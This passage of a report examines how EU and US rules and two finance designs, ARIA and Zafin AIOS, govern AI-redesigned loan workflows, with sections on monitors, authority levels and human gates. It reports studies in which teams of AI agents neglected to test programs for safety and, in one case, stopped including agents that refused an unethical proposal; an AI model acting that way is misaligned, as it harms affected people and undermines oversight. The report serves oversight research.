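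Before a system's first use, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. The requirements include risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026). Under *Article 43*, on the European Commission's website, providers of all Annex III systems except biometric ones do this assessment themselves, without having to involve anyone outside the firm, unless the Commission later decides otherwise.

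The system must also log events automatically, partly so that people can recognise a substantial change. The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. To explain why it refused Ortiz's application, the bank would need to link those logs to the version of the workflow that handled it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules. They now apply to Annex III uses such as credit from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. A private lender's system already in service when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore install a loan workflow in November 2027 and stay outside the high-risk rules by leaving its design unchanged. If an AI system kept redesigning the workflow, the bank would soon lose that exemption, and it would not have planned for the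 changes in an earlier assessment.

### Oversight while the system runs

*Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret and reverse its output, and stop it. Someone at the bank must therefore be able to overturn Ortiz's refusal, but the article doesn't require anyone to review that refusal.

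The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since reviewers in experiments missed many errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for concentrating on providers and so failing to adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A vendor can display a warning on the loan officer's screen, but the bank decides whether she has 96 seconds or 20 minutes for each case.

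Article 14 covers human oversight while an AI system is in use, so it doesn't determine who should design a workflow. A workflow could comply or fail whether an AI or a committee designed it. But the article does limit an AI designer indirectly. The provider has to identify the oversight measures before the system goes into service, so a redesign that later removes one may count as a substantial modification.

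### When a redesign requires a new assessment

A substantial modification is a change made after a system has gone into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. In symbols,

substantial = not F and (C or P),

where F means that the provider foresaw the change, C that it affects compliance and P that it alters the purpose. If F is true, the change is never substantial, whatever its effects. The system must still meet the requirements, but nobody has to assess it again.

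In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on how to apply this definition. The right-hand column below is an inference based partly on Schnurr's recruitment examples.

| Unplanned change by the AI designer | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| Rewording the request for a missing payslip | Probably not |
| Raising the threshold for human approval from €25,000 to €250,000 | Probably, because it weakens human oversight |
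| Giving the credit agent applicants' shopping histories | Probably, because a new kind of data can change accuracy and bias |
| Moving the identity check after the credit assessment | Unclear without testing whether the verdicts change |
| Extending the workflow from car loans to mortgages | Unclear, because the purpose grows within one listed use |
| Using it to screen job applicants as well | Almost certainly, because recruitment is a separate listed use |

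The fourth row is the difficult one for workflows. *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, gives "software architecture" as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so make a system new. Read broadly, this would cover almost every redesign, because the arrangement of the agents is the architecture. Han's experiment somewhat supports that reading, since rearranging the agents changed half the verdicts. But the broad reading would also require a new assessment whenever two steps swapped places.

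Schnurr takes a narrower rule of thumb from European product law. A change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so requires new protective measures. The firm then doesn't have to repeat tests on parts the change doesn't affect. This could save a carmaker a lot of work, but it may save a bank less because changing one agent's output changes the next one's input.

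### When the lender becomes the provider

If the bank buys a workflow that redesigns itself only in ways the vendor planned for, the vendor remains the provider. If the bank uses its own AI designer to change that workflow, and the change is a substantial modification, the bank becomes the provider of the modified system and must assess it. Under the 2026 amendment, the vendor must help by supplying documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing.

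The bank also becomes the provider if it turns a general-purpose tool, such as a coding agent or an office assistant, into a system for assessing borrowers. The vendor then has no duty to help under this rule if it has clearly specified that its product must not be changed into a high-risk system. Makers of general-purpose tools have an obvious reason to specify this, which could leave the bank assessing a system whose inner workings it can't examine.

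Only a person or an organisation can be a provider, so the bank could not pass the role to the AI system that made the change. Schnurr finds the rule harder to apply when nobody decided on the high-risk use. For example, a loan officer might ask an office assistant to summarise ten applications, and the assistant might also rank the applicants. The Act leaves it unclear whether the vendor or the bank would then be responsible.

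A bank that tested a candidate workflow on real applicants, for example by sending one in twenty through it, could not rely on the Act's exemption for research before launch, which excludes testing in real-world conditions. The Act separately allows high-risk systems to be tested on real people, but it requires a testing plan, registration and participants' informed consent. Schnurr adds that authorities might instead treat such a trial as use of the modified system, which could require a new assessment. The bank could avoid these problems by testing on old applications.

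### The exception for planned changes

Article 43 has an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

Recital 128 describes learning as automatically adapting how functions are carried out, which fits a redesigned workflow well. A lawyer could object that nothing has learned, since an AI designer may rewrite a workflow without changing the model's weights. Even then, the definition of a substantial modification exempts planned changes in any system, whether or not it learns.

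Since the exception mentions performance, a bank probably couldn't rely on a sentence like "the system may reorder the steps" alone. It would also have to record how much the results may change. For instance, it might allow the approval rate to vary between 48% and 52%, and require income assessments to stay more than 97% accurate for both employees and the self-employed.

The weakness is that a bank that builds its own workflow both sets the range of allowed changes and approves it. An authority may examine the documents later, perhaps after a complaint, but no outsider has to read them before the system starts deciding applications.

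### The American plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does read the plan first. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For AI software that improves with new data, this could mean one application after another. Since December 2022, American law has let a maker have future changes authorised along with the device, in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides the plan into three parts:

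1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results it must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

A hypothetical program marks possible fractures on X-rays, and its maker plans to retrain it every year on new images. The protocol requires each version to find at least 95% of the fractures in a set of test images from several hospitals, none of them used in training. In the impact assessment, the maker considers whether retraining on images mostly from adults could make the program worse at finding fractures in children, and adds a separate test for them. If a version passes both tests, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again;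 otherwise, the maker does not release it to hospitals.

A real example is Caption Guidance, which coaches users through taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future changes, before such plans appeared in the law.

A plan may cover both changes that people make by hand and changes that software makes automatically. Under a 2024 FDA draft for devices in general, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". The FDA Group, a consultancy, considers plans generally unsuitable for changes that address safety problems or recalls, add new patient populations or may need new clinical data. Most of the plans the FDA had reviewed by December 2024 were for devices that use machine learning, according to the FDA's earlier version of the guidance.

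That version also contains a useful precaution against drift. For many new devices, the maker shows that the device is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised, not a version changed later under the plan, so a run of small updates can't lower the standard for the next device.

### Approving a range of workflows

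The European exception and the American plan rest on the same idea, which a bank could adopt whether or not a law required it. People define a range of allowed designs R, a set of tests t₁ to tₘ and a pass mark b for each test. A new workflow W may go live if

W is in R, and tₖ(W) ≥ bₖ for every k from 1 to m.

If a new workflow does not meet the conditions, the bank keeps the last version that did. The search can still aim for the highest score, but only among workflows that qualify. The AI designer must not be able to change the range, the tests or the fallback, as with a fixed floor on refusals in the AFlow experiment.

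This could make frequent redesign affordable. In the earlier hypothetical example, validating one new workflow cost $60,000 in staff time. If approving a range of changes in advance cost $180,000, it would be cheaper than separate validations from the fourth redesign onwards, ignoring the small cost of running the tests.

But a workflow's possible changes are much harder to list than a fracture detector's. The retrained detector still takes in X-rays and marks fractures, so validators can test it on the same images. Suppose a bank lets its AI designer make or skip each of three independent changes to its loan workflow, such as reordering two steps. There are 2³ = 8 possible workflows, and validators can read and test them all. With twelve such changes, there are 2¹² = 4,096. If the designer can write new code, like the one in Meta-Harness, there is no finite list of possible workflows.

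A bank could instead specify what must stay the same in every version:

- Every loan above €25,000 stops for a loan officer.
- So does every application with contradictory documents.
- The agents use no new source of personal data.
- Each refusal letter gives the reason recorded in the decision.

A program can check the first of these by confirming that every path to a payment in the workflow passes through the approval gate. If the bank relies on a model to notice contradictions, it needs to test the second with invented applications.

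The JRC, the European Commission's research service, has explored a similar approach for general-purpose models, which measures how much a model's answers or abilities have changed rather than looking only at how someone altered it. That seems more promising for workflows than a list of edits. But it is unclear whether a list of fixed properties would count as determining the changes in advance under the AI Act, and the FDA's preference for a few specific changes suggests it would want something narrower.

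The tests also have to cover the whole workflow. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, a second uses the rating to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, within its approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. The other two now receive ratings that mean something slightly different from those used in their tests, so the alarm may work less well even though nobody has changed it. The same could happen at the bank if a vendor recalibrated the identity agent's score. Every component would stay within its range, but the bank would not have tested the resulting workflow.

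The time available for testing limits this approach. A bank that redesigns its workflow nightly can run a few hundred invented applications through the new version before morning. If AI writes a new workflow for each applicant, the bank can check in a second or so that the required steps are present, but it can't run the full set of tests while Ortiz waits. The range of pre-approved changes would then have to be narrow, perhaps a choice among steps and orders that validators had already tested together.

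### Ranges that are too wide or too narrow

The main objection is that nobody knows where to set the limits. Schnurr points out that providers can choose the scope of the first assessment strategically, because it determines who will have to reassess the system later. A bank could write that its AI designer "may change any step to improve speed or accuracy", then argue that it had foreseen every change and that none was substantial. This is especially tempting when the bank approves its own range of permitted changes.

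A range can also be too narrow. If a small correction requires a new assessment, a bank may leave a known fault in place for weeks. Schnurr warns that too broad a reading of substantial modification would discourage firms from improving their systems, and he wants routine updates left out of it. (CERRE, the think tank that published his paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that approach, though he is responsible for the conclusions.)

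To address the danger of a wide range, he suggests a periodic review of whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. He presents this as an option for the Commission to weigh against the extra work. The review seems worth that work for a workflow that changes every night, since small changes add up quickly.

The review could also correct the range. The range is too narrow if the bank keeps rejecting changes that later tests show to be harmless, and too wide if changes inside it cause wrongful refusals. The bank will notice sooner when the range is too narrow, because its own staff lose time, while a wrongly refused applicant may borrow elsewhere. It should therefore start with a narrow range and widen it only when tests on complete workflows support doing so. Someone other than the people who set the range should carry out the review. The FDA independently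 reviews a device maker's plan before any change takes place, but a European lender that builds its own workflow would have to appoint an independent reviewer.

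## Two designs for finance that reserve authority for people: ARIA and Zafin AIOS

Two designs for regulated finance, both described in papers from autumn 2026, let AI agents choose how to do much of their work but leave people to decide how much authority the agents have. Zafin AIOS is a commercial product, and ARIA is a research proposal. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), by de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero of the Santander AI Lab, proposes ARIA to govern whole groups of agents, because agents that each pass their own controls can still discriminate as a group. Its evidence is a short proof and two simulations. The researchers have not tested ARIA in a working bank, and the paper does not describe systems that Santander runs.

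### How a workflow can discriminate when every agent passes

The proof concerns people with thin files, meaning little credit history. A lender knows less about them, so its estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain. A cautious credit agent lowers each applicant's score to allow for this:

score = estimate − λ × uncertainty,

where λ is the agent's level of caution. (The full version adds some random error.)

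Suppose Maria Ortiz has a short credit history and Daniel Reed has a long one. The agent estimates both at 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty of 0.65 for Ortiz and 0.30 for Reed. If λ is 0.3, Reed scores 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51 and Ortiz scores 0.60 − 0.195 = 0.405. With a pass mark of 0.45, only Reed gets a loan. The bank's control checks that applicants with the same score get the same decision, and the agent passes because these two scores differ.

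Suppose the estimates in each group are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The agent approves 46% of applicants with long files and 35.5% of those with thin files, although the two groups are equally creditworthy. The gap is λ × (0.65 − 0.30), so it widens as the agent becomes more cautious.

In the simulation, 200 credit components using rules of this kind received the same signal about loan losses and became more cautious over 400 rounds. The gap in approval rates rose from 5 percentage points to 41, though no component failed its check. When a monitor tracked the overall gap and could restrict the components, the gap stayed at about 5.2 points. That monitor had perfect information and acted without delay, which no bank's monitor could do.

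The example proves less than the paper's title suggests. A single agent would produce the same kind of gap, and comparing the two groups' approval rates would reveal it. The control failed because it tested consistency rather than outcomes.

The case is stronger when agents work in a chain, because small gaps at each one add up. Suppose the bank does check outcomes and allows each agent a gap of up to five percentage points between the two groups' pass rates. Its intake, identity and credit agents are all within that limit, each passing 95% of the long-file applicants who reach them and 91% of the thin-file ones. After all three, 86% of long-file applicants remain but only 75% of thin-file ones, a gap of about ten points. A fourth check with the same pass rates would widen it to 13. Testing the agents one at a time therefore can't show whether the whole workflow meets the limit, since that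 also depends on how many checks the workflow designer includes.

American law on such gaps is unsettled. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues rely partly on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and on the doctrine of disparate impact. Under that doctrine, a lender can be liable for unequal effects it did not intend. An amendment that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the doctrine from the regulation, although Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not agree with the change. Two organisations sued over the amendment on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a group that represents them.

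### Teams of agents that behave worse than one

The simulated components were simple formulas. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested teams of language models in *Aligning AI Teams* and found a similar failure to add up.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching enough cases in the test group would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which requirement to miss. Sometimes a single agent did the whole job. Otherwise, a manager agent running on the same model split the job into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent, and the coding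 agents could not message each other.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases that the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share the single agent's program caught. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was three points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points with the other four models. A bank therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or from the same team's results on other tasks.

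Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem for someone else. They had an AI model read the transcripts and note whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, saw that it missed sick patients and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents beat teams by 24.1 points on the sepsis task. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so they accounted for 84% of the original gap. On the news task they accounted for 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the 84% doesn't prove that they caused the gap.

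In these teams, an AI manager split the program into modules, and checking whether the finished program was safe could easily end up as nobody's job, much like accommodation in the travel-planning workflow. The study had no human managers for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have divided the work better.

The researchers then changed how the teams were organised. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. Giving one coder that responsibility, with authority to change any file, worked much better on sepsis. The researchers also had the manager write safety requirements for the whole system and share them with the coders before dividing up the work.

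| Change from the ordinary team | Gain in safety score, sepsis | Gain in safety score, news |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Manager writes safety requirements | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Safety lead and requirements together | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |

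When the AI manager writes the requirements, it does part of the design work by deciding what the other agents must protect and then dividing the job among them. People had decided only that there must be a requirements document. This supports delegating some of the design, but on both tasks the document alone helped less than a single agent did. The document seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them test the finished program more often. The safety lead alone made almost no difference on the news task, and only the document and the safety lead together worked fairly reliably.

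These results come from tasks with impossible goals and from the models of one company, Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found a more disturbing way for a team to lose a safeguard. The researchers gave teams consulting jobs based on real enforcement cases, including one about raising a regional bank's profits. When some agents refused to take part in a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Refusals explained only about 22% of the ethical gap between teams and single agents, so most of the gap remained even when both produced a proposal.

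### What people and agents may change under ARIA

ARIA starts with a written policy that sets limits on results across all applicants, such as the largest acceptable gap in approval rates, and names who may grant exceptions. It then adds a monitor that compares the agents' combined decisions with what the bank expected:

M₂ = 1 − D(observed, expected) / log 2,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. M₂ is 1 when the decisions match expectations exactly and 0 when the two have nothing in common.

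Suppose the hypothetical bank expects to approve 60% of applications, refuse 30% and refer 10% to a loan officer. After a redesign, the workflow still approves 60% but refuses 37% and refers only 3%. M₂ falls only to about 0.98, so the alarm must be sensitive to detect that most referrals have disappeared. If the workflow instead refused more thin-file applicants and offset this by refusing fewer others, M₂ would stay at 1 unless the bank counted the two groups separately.

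In the second simulation, M₂ warned a median of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that checked only for forbidden actions. But de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues built the simulation so that the mix of harmless actions shifted first, which is what M₂ detects.

ARIA also separates an agent's capabilities from the authority it is given. The five levels of authority range from human review of every output to human audits of the results afterwards. Raising an agent's level requires documented human approval, evidence from stress tests, a time limit and a way to reverse the decision. Lowering it can happen immediately, and monitoring software can trigger it.

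Checkpoints in the bank's systems enforce these levels while the agents work. If a monitor detects a problem, the bank can watch the agents more closely, reduce their authority, isolate them or shut them down. One monitor checks for agents that repeatedly approach a limit without crossing it. It might have caught Ruth's monthly requests for $9,000 from the trust company.

Incidents and near misses lead to proposed policy changes, which staff test on old or artificial cases before anyone approves them. AI agents can help by attacking the system to find its weaknesses. The bank also measures the skill of the people who oversee the agents before it automates the work, then gives them regular practice on realistic cases and recertifies them. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues want to compare overseers with and without this practice after 6, 12 and 24 months, since nobody yet knows how well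 the practice works.

| Change | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The policy and its limits | The board and senior management |
| More authority for an agent | The business that owns the agent, after consulting risk, compliance and legal staff |
| Less authority, or a shutdown | The business and its risk control staff; the platform team carries it out |
| A rule revised after an incident | The risk committee; the rule's owner prepares and tests the revision |
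| Training and tests for overseers | Senior managers, with human resources |

Internal audit examines all of these but operates none of them.

ARIA doesn't specify who writes the workflow. A bank could treat an AI designer as another agent, one that could propose new workflows but not raise its own authority or relax the limit on the approval gap. The monitor could then reveal flaws in some designs whose parts had all passed their tests, but only after real applicants had been processed under those designs.

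### Zafin AIOS: fixed steps and three gates

Zafin, a Canadian company that sells software to banks, launched AIOS in June 2026 after using it internally. Daya, Dunlap and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance*, describe how AIOS works and report results from Zafin's own software development. All six work for Zafin, so both the description and the results come from the company itself.

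A product manager starts a request by describing what customers need. At the intake gate, a person accepts the request or sends it back. An agent then writes a plan. After a person reviews the plan at the second gate, the agent carries it out. At the last gate, a person reviews the result. Riskier work can get more reviews than simple work. If an agent finds the request ambiguous, it asks a question, and work pauses until it gets an answer.

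The order of the steps and the position of the gates are fixed. Within a step, the agent chooses its own approach, but it can't finish without the required evidence. Each agent has its own identity in the staff directory and only the access its role needs.

The system keeps the plan and the reasons for its stages, a transcript of every step, the tests, and an explanation of what changed. It also records which model acted, what it cost, and when a person approved or rejected the work. Old versions of the workflow remain available. These records come much closer to meeting Han's rule than a stored verdict would, because an auditor can see which route a request took.

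Daya and colleagues studied 49 real requests for new features. Developers estimated how much of the work AIOS had saved them, and team leaders checked the estimates:

- On a complex system that calculates prices for banking products, the average saving was 38% over 30 requests.
- On a simpler application that bankers use to negotiate deals, it was 76% over 19 requests.
- The overall average was 53%, and people had to steer or correct the work 2.9 times per request.

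Nobody did the same work without AIOS for comparison, and the study didn't measure code quality. It reports that the access controls and audit records stayed in place, but not whether reviewers at the gates caught any mistakes. The results also don't apply directly to lending, because a software feature can be tested before release in ways that a decision about Ortiz cannot.

The way agents carry out the workflow can also change even if its steps don't. After a successful job, an agent writes a case study, which later agents can consult once a person has reviewed it. The review is a sensible precaution, because agents in other experiments saved and reused unsafe procedures. But approving a case study may affect how agents do hundreds of later jobs, so it deserves as much care as approving a change to the steps.

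### Comparing control, records and delay

| | ARIA | Zafin AIOS |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the workflow | Left open | The institution that uses it |
| Who may alter it | People approve new policies and greater authority; monitors may restrict agents | The institution; agents choose only their approach within a step |
| What it logs | Policy versions, changes of authority, overall results, interventions, overseers' tests | Requests, plans, transcripts, tests, costs, gate decisions |
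| Cost in delay | Named as something to measure | Not reported |

AIOS's records mostly follow one piece of work from start to finish, while ARIA's monitors track results across all cases. A bank would need both, because a transcript could show why the workflow refused Ortiz, but only the overall figures could show that it refuses people with thin files more often.

The missing figures on delay matter because a process can take less effort and still finish later. Daya and colleagues recorded the total time each request took but published only the estimated effort. Suppose a feature used to take 20 hours of work and now takes 9.4, a saving of 53%. If it also waits four hours at each of three gates and one hour for each of 2.9 interventions, that adds about 15 hours, for a total of about 24. The old process presumably had queues as well, so AIOS may still be faster, but the published results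 don't show whether it is.

ARIA's delays would come mostly from false alarms, because its controls tighten quickly and loosen slowly. If a monitor wrongly restricted the credit agent in 5% of weeks, that would happen two or three times a year. If restoring the agent's authority took two weeks each time, loan officers would have to handle its cases for about five weeks a year.

### Do fixed gates waste the gains from redesign?

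Zafin's own marketing contains the best objection to fixed gates. According to Zafin's *The Agentic Operating Model* (2026), every stage of a traditional process adds another review, queue and approval, and organisations can gain by continually adapting their workflows. PYMNTS's *Zafin’s CEO Wants to Build the Control Tower for Enterprise AI* makes the point with factory robots, which did not pay off until factories redesigned lines that had been designed for human hands. A bank that puts fast agents into a workflow built around slow human handoffs may get little for its money.

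The objection is right about redesign, but it doesn't show that AI has to do it, or that it has to happen while the work is under way. Zafin says the customer institution defines AIOS's workflow rules and approval points, so the institution can remove a useless handoff and then keep the workflow fixed while the work runs. The reported savings also came from agents working between fixed gates, so keeping the gates preserves some of the benefit. Nobody has compared AIOS with a version that redesigns its own workflows, so we don't know how much benefit is lost.

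Continual redesign also causes delays that fixed gates avoid. Han argues that a bank should reauthorise its agents whenever their arrangement changes materially, which would use up much of the time that frequent redesign saves. Approving a range of designs in advance would reduce these delays, provided the AI is not allowed to change the gates.

Still, a gate should not be permanent just because it is easy to defend. ARIA would let people give an agent more authority as evidence accumulates, and Daya and colleagues suggest relying more on scheduled tests when there is too much work for people to review every item. AIOS already logs each gate decision, so a bank could count how often reviewers at a gate send work back. If they never do, either the agents no longer make mistakes at that stage or the reviewers have stopped finding them. Before removing the gate, the bank should plant a few faults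 to see whether the reviewers catch them.
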